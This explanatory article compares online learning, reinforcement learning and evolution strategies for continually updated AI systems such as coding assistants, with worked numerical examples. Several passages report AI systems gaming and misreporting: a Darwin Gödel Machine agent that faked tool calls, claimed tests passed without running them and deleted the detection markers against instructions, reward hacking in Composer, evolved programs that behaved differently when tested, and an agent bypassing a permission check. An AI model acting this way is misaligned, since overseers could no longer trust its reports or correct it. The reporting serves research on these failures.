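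Cursor had to release new versions to get this result because the training is on-policy. After an update, Tab makes some suggestions that its predecessor rarely or never made, and the old logs contain little or no evidence of how programmers would react to them. Cursor can find out only by deploying the new version. At 400 million requests a day, Tab handles some 25 to 33 million in each cycle of 1.5 to 2 hours. Users' reactions to one version are the training data for the next, so the method necessarily exposes real users to partly trained versions.

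Developers can avoid this if they have another source of reward. GitHub trained its own edit-suggestion model against an automatic grader on a large body of code samples, so it didn't need to release intermediate versions to users. But a model trained this way learns to produce what the grader scores highly, which may differ from what programmers want. Feedback from real users can lead to a similar problem. When Cursor later used live feedback for Composer, it encountered reward hacking, in which the model raised its score in ways that didn't serve the score's purpose.

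Jain's formula also leaves out much of what distinguishes reinforcement learning from a bandit problem. It draws the state of the code from a fixed distribution P(s) that doesn't depend on the model's parameters, even though accepted suggestions become part of the code the model sees later. Many language-model developers make a similar simplification by treating a whole response as one action with one reward, and they almost always set the discount factor γ to 1. Lambert expects discounting to matter again as models take more real multi-step actions, such as running code and browsing the web.

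### Exploring without knowing what is safe

Reinforcement learners have to explore, just as bandit algorithms do. Q-learning often uses the ε-greedy rule, which takes a random action with probability ε and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimated value. Policy-gradient methods explore by sampling from the policy's own probabilities. A bad trial in a simulator only wastes computing time, but one in a live product may leave a user with a bad result. Under heavy use, even rare actions happen often. At Tab's scale, an action that a policy takes once in a million requests happens 400 times a day.

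The learner's estimates may not even account for its own exploration. Imagine a robot that must cross a grid where the shortest route runs along the edge of a cliff. Each step gives a reward of −1, a fall gives −100, and the robot makes a random move 10% of the time. Q-learning's update assumes that the robot will take the best action at every later step, so it learns the route along the edge, and random moves sometimes send the robot over the cliff. A variant called SARSA replaces the maximum in the update with the value of the action that the learner actually takes next. Its estimates include the risk of a random move, so it learns a longer route away from the cliff and collects more reward during training. Q-learning's route is better for a robot that has stopped exploring, but a system that keeps learning after release never stops.

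SARSA still has to learn about the cliff by falling off it. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) describes this as the fundamental obstacle in safe exploration, because a learner has no direct way to find out which actions are catastrophic without trying them. If one of two untried actions is extremely good and the other extremely bad, the learner can't tell them apart. Researchers deal with this by assuming some knowledge in advance. Some assume that the developer can state the safety constraint exactly. Others assume a fallback policy that is safe by a known margin and a limit on how much harm any single step can do. These assumptions are plausible for a machine with a maximum safe temperature, but much harder to justify for an agent that can write and run arbitrary code.

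*On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) requires every policy the learner passes through during training to be safe, not just the final one. Stopping just before a violation isn't enough, because by then the learner may be unable to avoid it, like a driver who is still on the road but going too fast for the next bend. This is the appropriate standard for continual updating, because there is no final policy and users encounter the intermediate ones.

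### Sparse rewards and unstable training

Reinforcement learning works best when rewards are frequent and prompt. Suppose a model solves a hard problem once in 1,000 attempts and GRPO gives it eight attempts at a time. More than 99% of the groups will contain no success, so the model will learn nothing from them. Delay causes a different problem. Tab's reward depends on the user's immediate reaction, but a security flaw in an accepted suggestion may not be discovered for months, after training has already reinforced the suggestion.

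Credit assignment is also crude when a long answer gets a single reward. GRPO applies the same score to every token, so if a model makes a mistake, recovers and reaches the right answer, the update reinforces the mistake along with the recovery. PPO can use its second network to credit parts of the answer differently, but that network's estimates may be wrong.

Training can also become unstable even on problems that look trivial. *Reinforcement Learning* describes a classic example with seven states, two actions and no rewards. The correct value of every state is zero, and the learner could represent this exactly by setting all its parameters to zero, but the parameters grow without limit. The example combines three conditions that researchers call the "deadly triad": a formula or network that estimates values in place of a table, updates that rely on the learner's own estimates, and data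 from a policy other than the one being evaluated. Errors in the estimates feed into the targets for later estimates, and nothing in the data corrects them.

DQN reduced the problem by computing its targets with a copy of the network that it updated only occasionally. More recent work has proved that the estimates converge if the network is wide enough and its inputs and final weights stay within bounds. Using on-policy data also removes one of the three ingredients. In the simplest case, where the estimate is a weighted sum of features, this guarantees that the learner's estimates for a fixed policy converge. On-policy learning is therefore more stable, but it requires fresh data from each new version of the policy.

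## Evolutionary algorithms: varying candidates and keeping the better ones

An evolutionary algorithm doesn't estimate the value of each action, so it has no value estimates to go wrong. It makes varied copies of a candidate solution, tries them out, and builds the next batch from those that did best. The candidate can be a string of bits, the weights of a neural network or a whole computer program. The same cycle repeats in every case:

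1. Variation: the algorithm makes new candidates by changing or combining old ones.
2. Evaluation: it tries each candidate and gives it a fitness score.
3. Selection: it favours the candidates with higher scores.
4. Inheritance: it copies features of the selected candidates into the next generation.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) compares this process to horse breeding, with the fitness function selecting candidates as a breeder picks the fastest horses. The paper also describes experiments with no fitness function, in which small self-copying programs compete for memory or processor time and the best copiers spread.

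### A genetic algorithm

Suppose a software team has ten minutes to test each new version and six tests to choose from, each of which catches different bugs.

| Test | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes | 5 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Bugs caught | 10 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 1 |

A genetic algorithm can represent each plan as six bits, with 1 for a test that the team runs, so 001110 means running tests C, D and E. The fitness is the number of bugs caught, or 0 if the plan takes more than ten minutes. The first generation is four random plans: 001110 scores 15, 100001 scores 11, 010001 scores 8, and 110010 scores 0 because it takes 11 minutes.

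The algorithm keeps the best plan and breeds new ones from the best two. Crossover cuts both parents at the same point and swaps the ends. Cutting 100001 and 001110 after the third bit gives 100110, which scores 19, and 001001, which scores 7. Mutation flips a random bit. Flipping the fourth bit of 001110 gives 001010, which scores 10.

The best possible plan is 101010 (A, C and E), which catches 20 bugs. No single mutation improves the 19-point plan, because dropping a test catches fewer bugs and adding one exceeds the time limit. But crossing the 19-point plan with 001010 after the first bit produces the best plan. Always breeding from the top two plans would have excluded 001010, which ranked third. Many genetic algorithms therefore pick parents at random, with chances proportional to fitness. Under that method, 001010 would have about a 20% chance of being chosen at each pick.

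With six tests, the team could simply try all 64 plans. With 60 tests there are more than 10¹⁸.

### One parent and one child

Evolution strategies search over continuous numbers. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) traces them to work by Rechenberg and Schwefel in the 1970s. The simplest version adds random noise to one parent to produce one child, which replaces the parent if it scores higher.

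Say a code editor has one setting x, the delay before it shows a suggestion, and its score is 10 − (x − 3)². The algorithm doesn't have this formula and can only try values. Starting from x = 0, which scores 1, a run might go like this:

| Child | Noise | x | Score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.8 | 0.8 | 5.16 | replaces parent |
| 2 | −0.5 | 0.3 | 2.71 | discarded |
| 3 | +1.2 | 2.0 | 9.00 | replaces parent |
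| 4 | +1.6 | 3.6 | 9.64 | replaces parent |
| 5 | +0.7 | 4.3 | 8.31 | discarded |

The noise has to shrink as the search nears the optimum. If its standard deviation is 1, a child of x = 3.6 has about a 38% chance of improving on its parent, but a child of x = 3.1 has only about an 8% chance. A classic rule increases the noise when more than one child in five improves on its parent and reduces it when fewer do.

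### CMA-ES: learning the shape of the search

When candidates have several settings, adding equal noise in every direction can be very inefficient. Suppose the score drops steeply when two settings, x and y, rise together but hardly changes when one rises and the other falls. The good candidates then lie along a narrow diagonal ridge. Equal noise produces candidates that mostly miss the ridge unless the noise is very small, and then the search moves along the ridge slowly.

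CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy) learns to stretch the cloud along the ridge. Hansen (2016), in *The CMA Evolution Strategy*, writes the sampling rule as

x_k ~ m + σ · N(0, C)

Here m is the centre of the cloud and σ its overall size. C is the covariance matrix, which records how far the cloud extends in each direction and which settings vary together. In each generation the algorithm does the following:

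1. It samples a batch of candidates and ranks them by score.
2. It moves m to a weighted average of the best ones. With six candidates, the top three might get weights of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6.
3. It adjusts C so that steps like those that produced the best candidates become more likely. *Maximum Likelihood-based Online Adaptation of Hyper-parameters in CMA-ES* (2014) describes one part of this adjustment as a weighted sum over the successful steps.
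4. It enlarges σ if recent moves of m point the same way and shrinks it if they cancel out.

Only the ranking of the scores matters, so an extremely high score counts no more than any other first place. The ideal cloud of candidates has the same shape as the score's contour lines, though according to Hansen there is strong evidence but no rigorous proof of this. If the score curves 100 times more sharply in one direction than in another, the cloud should be ten times longer than it is wide, which makes the search as easy as climbing a round hill.

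The drawback is the size of C, which has n(n + 1)/2 separate entries for n parameters, or about 500,000 for 1,000 parameters and 2.5 × 10¹⁹ for seven billion. Qiu and colleagues mention an earlier project that used CMA-ES on a language model but tuned only 325 parameters in its last layer.

### Evolution strategies for large networks

To tune every parameter of a language model, Qiu and colleagues dropped the learned shape and used equal noise in all directions. Their update works as follows, with θ for the current parameters and α for the learning rate:

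1. Sample N noise vectors ε_1, …, ε_N, each with one random number per parameter.
2. Run the model with parameters θ + σε_n and record its score R_n, for each n.
3. Standardise the scores: Z_n = (R_n − mean) / standard deviation.
4. Move the parameters by the score-weighted average of the noise:

θ ← θ + α · (1/N) · Σ Z_n ε_n

Step 3 is the same calculation that GRPO applies to a group of answers. Here is one update for a model with two parameters and four noise vectors:

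| Noise vector | Score | Standardised score |
|---|---|---|
| (1.0, −0.5) | 5 | 0.63 |
| (−0.8, 0.3) | 3 | −0.63 |
| (0.4, 1.2) | 6 | 1.26 |
| (−0.6, −1.0) | 2 | −1.26 |

The weighted average is (0.60, 0.57), so with α = 0.1 the parameters move by (0.060, 0.057). This update moves the model towards high-scoring noise and away from low-scoring noise. No candidate survives unchanged, and the updated model is a new one that nobody has scored yet.

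An evolution strategy does not need backpropagation, the procedure most neural-network training uses to work out how each weight contributed to an error. Backpropagation has to store intermediate results from the whole network and requires a score that changes smoothly with the weights. An evolution strategy only runs the model and records a score, which can be a simple pass or fail.

The algorithm also needs only one score per complete run. Suppose a coding agent takes 200 steps and the finished program passes its test. Because the same noise was in the weights throughout, the algorithm can credit the result to the noise vector without working out which steps led to it. Qiu and colleagues also had each perturbed model always choose its most probable next token, so that differences in score came from the noise in the weights, not from random sampling.

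The program can store the starting number, or seed, for each noise vector instead of the vector itself. A computer's random number formula always produces the same sequence from the same seed, so the program can regenerate each vector when it needs it. For a model with seven billion parameters at two bytes each, storing the noise itself would take 14 gigabytes per vector, or 420 gigabytes for 30 vectors. With seeds, the program adds the noise one layer at a time, scores the model, and subtracts the same noise again, so it needs extra memory for only one layer.

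Qiu and colleagues got good results searching over billions of parameters with a population of 30. Earlier work used populations of 10,000 or more on models with a few million parameters at most, and researchers had generally expected a search over billions to need impossibly many candidates.

### Evolving programs

Random changes work on weights because a small change in a weight usually has a small effect, but a random change to a program's text usually breaks it. Older program-evolution systems made changes using handwritten rules, which are hard to design. Newer ones use a language model to propose the changes and an automatic test to select among them.

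AlphaEvolve, from Google DeepMind, is the best-known example (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025). It starts with a working but often crude program and a function that scores it. The system samples a parent program from its database, along with other earlier programs for inspiration, and puts them in a prompt with their scores. Language models write an edit, and the system runs the edited program and adds it to the database if it is promising. When the researchers removed the evolution and gave the models the same starting program every time, results got worse on both problems they tried.

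The system found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The best previous method that also extends to larger matrices, published in 1969, needed 49. The system also wrote a short formula for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres. The formula recovers on average 0.7% of the company's computing resources, and Google preferred it to a reinforcement learning system partly because engineers could read and debug it.

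For many mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve works better when it evolves a program that searches for the answer. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, tried it on 67 problems. They gave each evolved program a time limit, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best construction so far, so one slow call to a language model could lead to millions of quick trials. Adding a weaker model sometimes helped, possibly because its suggestions were more varied. The system did best on problems that needed the right combination of known ideas, and Georgiev and colleagues doubt it is the right tool where progress requires a deep new insight.

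Google engineer Laurynas Tamulevičius says the company has since made AlphaEvolve generally available to its cloud customers. An open-source counterpart, *CodeEvolve* (2025), matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In AlphaEvolve, the evolving program is separate from the system that edits it. The Darwin Gödel Machine also uses evolution, but on a coding agent that edits its own code. It is named after the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical system that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is beneficial. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replaced them with tests in *Darwin Gödel Machine*.

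The agent is Python code built around a language model whose weights stay frozen. In each iteration, the system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. The parent reads the logs of its own test runs, proposes an improvement and writes it into a copy of its code. If the new agent can still edit code, it joins the archive. Agents with high scores and few children are the most likely to be picked as parents, but any agent in the archive can be picked.

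After 80 iterations, the best agent solved 50% of tasks on SWE-bench, a set of real bugs from open-source projects, up from 20% for the first agent. On Polyglot, a benchmark with several programming languages, the figure rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The changes included more precise editing tools and making several attempts at a task before choosing one. They also helped when the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model used during the search. With the newer model, the original agent scored 19% and the evolved one 59.5%.

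The archive mattered for the same reason that plan 001010 did in the genetic algorithm. Twice in the best agent's ancestry, a new version scored below its parent but later led to a better one. A variant of the system that kept only the latest working agent did worse.

Zhang and colleagues also tried to use the system to make agents more honest. With very long inputs, the language model sometimes wrote out a fake command and fake results instead of running anything. In one case it reported that six tests had passed when it hadn't run any. To detect this, the researchers had the agent's code insert markers whenever the agent really used a tool. If the model's own text contained the markers, it was imitating tool use. The best possible score on this check was 2.

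One agent reached 2.0 after only two modifications, but it still faked tool use. It had deleted the code that inserted the markers, despite an instruction not to change the markers, so the detector had nothing to find. Another agent scored 1.67 with genuine improvements, but a developer who went by the score alone would have chosen the first. The researchers had hidden the detection code from the agents, and they found that this kind of gaming was more frequent when the agents could see it.

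Later systems let more of the process change. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by the performance of whole family lines, and Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its own tools while it works on a task. The Darwin Gödel Machine could not edit its archive or its rule for choosing parents. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), the 2026 system Hyperagents makes the procedure for self-modification editable too. If such a system can alter its own selection rule, a test of today's agent shows even less about what the process will produce next.

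### Exploited fitness functions

Deleting the markers is one example of a long-standing problem, in which evolving systems score well without doing what their designers intended. Lehman and colleagues collected 32 anecdotes from researchers whose evolving systems had surprised them. In an experiment by Karl Sims, the fitness function rewarded simulated creatures for moving quickly over the ground. Some evolved into tall, rigid towers that gained speed by falling over instead of walking. In another case, a system for repairing software had to fix a faulty sorting program, and the test checked only whether the output was in order. The evolved program passed by returning an empty list, which counts as sorted.

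The case most relevant to safety testing comes from Charles Ofria's work. He wanted to stop self-copying programs from evolving to copy themselves faster, so he tested every mutant in a separate environment and removed those that were faster than their parents. Copying speeds rose anyway, because the test environment always supplied the same inputs and the programs had evolved to stop copying when they received them. He then randomised the inputs to match the normal environment, but some programs evolved to use their faster behaviour only some of the time, so some of them still passed. This required no plan to deceive anyone, because the test removed only the mutants that showed their speed while being tested.

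The collection was a "greatest hits" selection from 90 submissions, so it can't show how often such things happen. But the problem has persisted with language models. Georgiev and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve exploited loopholes in its scoring programs, for example when a program checked only at certain points a condition that had to hold everywhere.

Designers can sometimes close a loophole by changing how the fitness function awards points. Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, used an evolution strategy to train models to judge whether they knew an answer. If the fitness function had rewarded only accurate self-assessment, a model could have got full marks by answering every question wrongly and saying that it didn't know. Their fitness function instead gave one point for a correct answer and one for an accurate self-assessment.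 A model that says it didn't know therefore gets one point out of two whether its answer is right or wrong, so it gains nothing from a deliberate mistake.

That works when the designer has thought of the loophole. Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, give the example of a coding agent that finishes a task by bypassing a permission check, stores the trick as a reusable skill and gets a high score. An evaluator that scores only task completion will keep favouring agents that inherit the trick. They recommend adding security checks to the selection step, which would stop violations that the checks can detect.

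### Costly and noisy evaluation

Each candidate has to be tested separately. AlphaEvolve can use around 100 hours of computing time to evaluate one program, and one Darwin Gödel Machine run on SWE-bench took about two weeks. Writing a good fitness function can take even longer. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of scientists using AlphaEvolve, found that the scientists spent many months working out the constraints and rewards that led to valid solutions.

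Shorter tests use less compute but give noisier scores, and selecting the highest scorers favours lucky candidates. Suppose 80 agents all have a true success rate of 40% and each attempts 60 random tasks. The best of them will score about 55% on average, just by luck. Zhang and colleagues dealt with this by testing in stages. An agent first attempted 10 tasks, then 50 more if it could still edit code, and on SWE-bench only the strongest went on to 200. Their best Polyglot agent scored 38% on the 50 tasks used during the search but 30.7% on the full benchmark. Selecting on noisy scores would produce this kind of drop.

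### Evolution in live use

Evolving a system on live users would expose them to many untested variants at once. If Cursor trained Tab with an evolution strategy that used 30 noise vectors, it would have to serve 30 different models in each two-hour cycle, or 360 a day. Small noise would keep most of these models close to the current one, but random changes to a model that already works well are more likely to harm it than improve it.

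Splitting the traffic also makes rare faults harder to notice. If Cursor split about 30 million requests per cycle among 30 variants, each would get about one million. A variant that leaked a password once in a million requests would do so about once before Cursor replaced it, and a single leak would hardly affect its score. Checking all 30 variants beforehand would protect the users who tried them, but the update then combines the variants' noise into another model that also needs testing.

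The systems described here avoided the problem by testing candidates away from users during evolution. Google scored the candidates for its scheduling formula in a simulator built on past workloads, then checked the winner on recent data that the search had not used before deploying it in its data centres. Zhang and colleagues ran their agents in isolated environments and did not deploy them. This approach requires a sufficiently realistic simulator or benchmark, which is much easier to build for data-centre workloads than for people's reactions to a coding assistant.

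## How the three methods are related and where they differ

An evolutionary algorithm changes the make-up of a population, while Hedge and a policy gradient change the probabilities of a single learner's choices. In the simplest setting, with one situation and a fixed list of options, all three can follow the same formula. Their formulas differ when actions have delayed effects or when one network has to handle many situations.

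### The shared update rule

Suppose a learner picks option a with probability π(a) and earns reward r(a). Hedge, written for rewards instead of losses, changes the probabilities to

π_new(a) = π(a) · exp(η r(a)) / Σ_b π(b) · exp(η r(b))

Biologists have the same formula for a different process. Imagine a population so large that chance plays no part, in which a share π(a) of the individuals are of type a. Each of them leaves f(a) exact copies of itself on average. The share of type a in the next generation is then π(a) f(a) divided by the population's average fitness. This is the discrete replicator equation, and with f(a) = exp(η r(a)) it is identical to Hedge. As η shrinks, both approach the continuous replicator equation:

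dπ(a)/dt = π(a) · [ r(a) − r̄ ]

where r̄ is the average reward. Options that beat the average grow and the others shrink.

The match depends on how one defines fitness. *Multiplicative weights in monotropic games* (2014) replaces the exponentials with linear approximations, which gives a slightly different discrete version. The two versions agree closely only when the steps are small.

Hedge is linked to reinforcement learning through the softmax policy, which gives each option a parameter θ_a and chooses it with probability exp(θ_a) / Σ_b exp(θ_b). The ordinary policy gradient changes θ_a by η π(a) [r(a) − r̄]. The natural policy gradient measures the size of a step by how far it moves the policy's probabilities rather than its parameters. With a single state, this removes the factor π(a), so θ_a changes by η [r(a) − r̄]. Adding to θ_a multiplies the option's probability, and r̄ cancels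 when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one, which leaves the Hedge update. Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019) prove in *Neural Replicator Dynamics* that Hedge is linked to both the replicator equation and the natural gradient.

Hedge needs the reward of every option, but *Learning through reinforcement and replicator dynamics* (Börgers and Sarin, 1997) had already connected the replicator equation to a learner that observes only its own payoff. In a simple model of this kind, the learner picks an option, earns a reward r between 0 and 1, and moves that option's probability a fraction ηr of the way towards 1. The other probabilities shrink in proportion. The average change in π(a) is η π(a) [r(a) − r̄], which is the replicator equation again. A single run is noisy, but the noise averages out over many small steps.

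### A two-option example

Options A and B pay 1 and 0. Each starts with a probability of 50%, and the step size η is 0.5.

- Hedge multiplies A's weight by exp(0.5) = 1.649 and leaves B's unchanged, so A's probability becomes 1.649 / 2.649, or 62.2%.
- Under the replicator equation, each A individual leaves 1.649 copies for every one that a B individual leaves. A's share is again 62.2%.
- The natural gradient compares each reward with the average of 0.5. It raises A's parameter by 0.25 and lowers B's by 0.25, which multiplies the odds of A by exp(0.5) and gives 62.2%.
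- The ordinary gradient also multiplies each of those changes by the option's probability, 0.5. The parameters move by only 0.125 each, and A ends at 56.2%.

An evolution strategy can update the same two parameters, scoring each perturbed policy by its average reward. If the update divides by the noise scale σ and doesn't standardise the scores, its average step approaches the ordinary gradient step as σ shrinks, and again moves A to about 56.2%. A single step using 30 small noise vectors, with the current average reward subtracted from each score, would usually move A to between 54.6% and 57.8%.

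The ordinary gradient's extra factor matters most when the better option has become rare. If A's probability starts at 1%, Hedge raises it to 1.64% in one step and past 50% in ten. The ordinary gradient raises it to only 1.01% in one step and takes about 110 steps to reach 50%, because a learner that samples its own actions at first tries A only about once in 100 rounds. Dividing the rewards by their standard deviation, as GRPO does, makes the average step about ten times larger when A is at 1%, if the groups are big enough.

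Hennes and colleagues show how badly this can affect a learner when conditions change. In their game of matching pennies, the learner wins by naming the same side of a coin as its opponent, who plays heads for the first 40% of rounds and tails for the rest. When they added a third action that always loses, the ordinary gradient's regret grew in proportion to the number of rounds, while Hedge's stayed constant. By the time the opponent switched, the ordinary gradient was choosing tails so rarely that it could not recover quickly.

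This slowness can benefit a product that keeps learning, because it delays the return of undesirable actions that earlier training made rare, as well as useful ones. The undesirable actions can still return, since a softmax policy never gives any action a probability of exactly zero.

### Where the likeness ends

The example has no states, so nothing the learner does affects its later choices. Agarwal and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, show that with many states the natural gradient applies the same rule in each of them:

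π_new(a | s) ∝ π(a | s) · exp( η A(s, a) / (1 − γ) )

The advantage A(s, a) replaces the reward. In online learning the losses come from outside the learner, whereas an advantage depends on what the learner will do in later states. The advantage therefore changes whenever the policy changes, and in practice the learner has to estimate it.

If the learner knew every advantage exactly and kept a separate parameter for every action in every state, its policy would come within ε of the best possible return after at most 2 / ((1 − γ)² ε) updates, given rewards between 0 and 1 and a suitable step size. This limit does not depend on the number of states. For γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, it is 2,000 updates.

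In practice, learners estimate advantages from their own attempts, which may never reach a distant reward. Agarwal and colleagues analyse a chain of states with a reward only at the far end, where the policy chooses the forward action less than a quarter of the time. For a chain of about 1,000 states, the ordinary gradient is smaller than 10⁻¹¹⁹, even though the policy's return is at least 125 below the best possible. A developer who watched only the size of the updates might conclude that training had finished. In theory, the natural gradient avoids this problem because it cancels out the effect of how rarely the policy visits each state, but a learner that never reaches the reward still has no evidence of it to learn from.

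The similarity also breaks down for large networks. When a policy is stored as a table, making one suggestion more likely in Python code doesn't affect any other situation. A network uses the same weights for every situation, so the update also shifts probabilities that the feedback wasn't about. The exact natural gradient is also impractical for a large network, because it uses a matrix that describes how every pair of parameters jointly affects the policy, which is as unmanageable as CMA-ES's covariance matrix.

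Hennes and colleagues avoid the extra computation by applying the natural gradient only at the network's output and the ordinary gradient everywhere else, which changes one line of the usual algorithm. They tested this on two simplified forms of poker and a bidding card game, using small networks and reversing the rewards partway through training. Their method approached equilibrium play faster than the ordinary gradient in all three games. Some of the practical benefit therefore carries over to the networks, although the regret guarantee doesn't automatically apply to them.

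The replicator equation also assumes an infinite population. Suppose option A has a 1% share in a population of 100, and its fitness is 1.649 times B's. Its expected share rises to 1.64%. But if the next generation consists of 100 random draws, there is a 19% chance that none is an A, and selection alone can't bring A back after that. This is partly why evolutionary algorithms need mutation. Hedge doesn't lose options this way because its probabilities never reach exactly zero.

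Recombination changes what selection acts on. According to *On Sex, Evolution, and the Multiplicative Weights Update Algorithm* (Meir and Parkes, 2015), a population that reproduces without recombination behaves like one learner using multiplicative weights, the family of rules that includes Hedge. *Multiplicative Updates in Coordination Games and the Theory of Evolution* (Chastain, Livnat and colleagues, 2012) finds that with recombination, each gene behaves like a separate learner choosing among its own variants, and all the genes share the same payoff, the fitness of the whole organism. Its proof assumes an infinite population, no mutation and very small fitness differences.

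A gene variant can then die out even though it belongs to the best combination. Suppose two genes each have an old variant, with a 90% share, and a new one. Two old variants together have a fitness of 1, two new ones 1.1, and a mixed pair 0.9. If the genes combine independently, a new variant is usually paired with an old one and has an average fitness of 0.92, against 0.99 for the old variant. Both new variants die out. Without recombination, the pair of new variants starts with a 1% share and eventually takes over. In *Game changing mutation*, Edhan and Hellman (2025) prove the general result that a recombining population climbs to a local optimum that depends on where it started, while one that only copies generally reaches the fittest type it contains.

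Biologists and computer scientists still disagree about what the connection explains. *Algorithms, games, and evolution* (2014), the later version of Chastain and colleagues' argument, suggests that it helps explain how species maintain diversity, because multiplicative weights balance performance against variety. Meir and Parkes extend the match to fitness differences of any size, but they reply that the supposed benefit arises simply because the population settles, whichever state it settles in. The match between the equations does not by itself prove that evolution has a learner's advantages.

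### Noise in actions and noise in parameters

Reinforcement learning usually explores by sampling different actions from one policy, while an evolution strategy explores by changing the policy's parameters. Both can estimate the same gradient, but with very different amounts of noise.

Action noise does better in the two-option example. If the learner subtracts the average reward of 0.5, choosing A and choosing B lead to the same update, which raises the probability of choosing A to 56.2%. An evolution strategy with a single small noise vector would move that probability to less than 53% half the time and to more than 72% about one time in 20. It would also shift both parameters up or down together by a random amount, which has no effect on the policy here. In a large network, a change that doesn't affect the training score may affect something else.

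Evolution strategies compare better with policy gradients when a long run of actions earns a single reward at the end. If a coding agent takes 200 steps before a single test, the policy gradient multiplies the test result by a sum of 200 terms, one for each action. If the terms are roughly independent, the variance of the estimate grows in proportion to the number of steps. An evolution strategy uses one noise vector for the whole run, so a longer run adds no such terms. It has more trouble with large numbers of parameters, because it adds noise to every parameter, including those that have little effect on the result.

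Qiu and colleagues cite a 2017 paper by Salimans and colleagues for the variance problem with long runs, and a 2019 analysis by Vemula and colleagues for how many samples each kind of exploration needs. In that analysis, the number of samples needed to explore in parameters grows with the square of the number of parameters, so doubling the parameters multiplies it by four. The number needed to explore in actions grows with the square of the number of action dimensions and the fourth power of the run's length, so doubling the length multiplies it by 16.

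By this reasoning, action noise suits Tab, which has a huge number of parameters and gets feedback almost immediately, while parameter noise suits small controllers with long tasks. A language model that works for hours towards one result has both a huge number of parameters and a long task, and the theory would seem to rule out an evolution strategy for it because of its size. Yet Qiu and colleagues needed only 30 noise vectors to tune billions of parameters. The likeliest explanation is that only a few directions in the parameter space affect the score much, so tuning is far easier than the raw parameter count suggests. The random changes in the other directions still accumulate, as *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (Hoy, Wang and Pan, 2026) shows.

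Parameter noise also changes the goal slightly. Unless σ is tiny, an evolution strategy improves the average score of many nearby models. According to Qiu and colleagues, an earlier experiment with a network of nearly 167,000 parameters found that this made models more robust to small changes in their weights. That might be useful in a system whose weights keep changing, though the finding concerns random changes, not ones selected by further training.

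### The methods side by side

The table compares typical versions: Hedge and EXP3 for online learning, policy gradients for reinforcement learning, and an evolution strategy that tunes a network.

| | Online learning | Reinforcement learning | Evolution strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback needed | A loss for every option (Hedge) or only for the chosen one (EXP3) | Rewards for the actions taken, possibly delayed | One score per complete evaluation |
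| What is varied | The choice among fixed options | Actions | Parameters |
| How credit is assigned | To each option, from its own loss | To actions, through estimated advantages | To a whole noise vector |
| What is guaranteed | Low regret on any sequence of losses | The best policy, for a table with exact advantages; nothing comparable for large networks | The right direction on average with small noise; no guarantee of a good final network |
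| Cost per update | One multiplication per option | Generating responses, plus backpropagation | Many evaluations, without backpropagation |
| What a tester must examine | Every option the learner might choose, and the record of losses | The new policy, including rare actions and situations outside the training data | The combined model as well as any variants that users meet, including abilities unrelated to the score |

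Online learning is the easiest of the three methods to test, provided the options stay fixed. A developer can test ten frozen models once, and the online learning algorithm Hedge can then shift between them without creating a new one. In reinforcement learning and evolutionary algorithms, each update produces a new, untested model.

### Systems that combine the methods

Developers often use one method inside another. In population-based training, several reinforcement learners train at the same time with different settings, such as the learning rate. The program periodically replaces the weakest learners with copies of the strongest and slightly changes the copied settings. Policy gradients adjust the millions of weights, while evolution adjusts the few settings that have no convenient gradient. Hennes and colleagues call such methods critical to scaling up reinforcement learning in complex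 environments with many agents. The copying also spreads any cheat that raises one learner's score.

AlphaEvolve combines the methods differently, since the language models that propose its edits were trained with gradient-based methods. Other researchers use evolution to improve prompts or merge trained models, according to Qiu and colleagues.

A code editor could also let a bandit algorithm choose among three models while reinforcement learning keeps updating each one. The bandit's regret bound would still hold, because it allows any sequence of losses. But "always use model A" would mean using whatever version of A existed in each round. Regret could stay low even if all three models got worse together.

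An ordinary release process can contain a small evolutionary algorithm. RLinf's A/B test keeps a newly trained version only if it beats the old one. This is the one-parent, one-child search, except that training produces the change instead of random mutation. Like other forms of selection, the test can promote a version that won by luck or one whose faults don't affect the score.

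## What happens when the methods are run on the same models

Evolution strategies (ES) became a serious alternative to reinforcement learning in 2017, when Salimans and colleagues used one to train networks to play Atari games. The work was easy to divide among many machines because each could test its own noisy copies of the network. But according to Qiu and colleagues, the method needed more trials than reinforcement learning. Most early work using ES on language models tuned only a small set of weights. In September 2025, Qiu and colleagues were the first to successfully use ES to tune every weight of models with billions of parameters.

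Most of the main comparisons on such models test ES against PPO or GRPO. One compares reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate ready-made answers. None includes Hedge or similar algorithms, which choose among fixed models instead of training them.

### Results on the new task

Qiu and colleagues mainly tested the methods on Countdown, in which a model has to write an arithmetic expression that uses a few given numbers to reach a target. They trained seven models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters and allowed each method the same number of graded answers. ES raised accuracy by 36.4 percentage points on average, compared with about 21 for GRPO and 17.9 for PPO. On Qwen-2.5-7B, ES reached 66.8%, compared with 57.5% for the best reinforcement learning run.

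The methods differed most sharply on the smallest model, which scored 14.4% under ES and 0.3% under both PPO and GRPO. Reinforcement learning can only reinforce answers that the model already produces, and this model almost never produced a correct one. ES adds noise to the weights, which can create a copy that produces correct answers.

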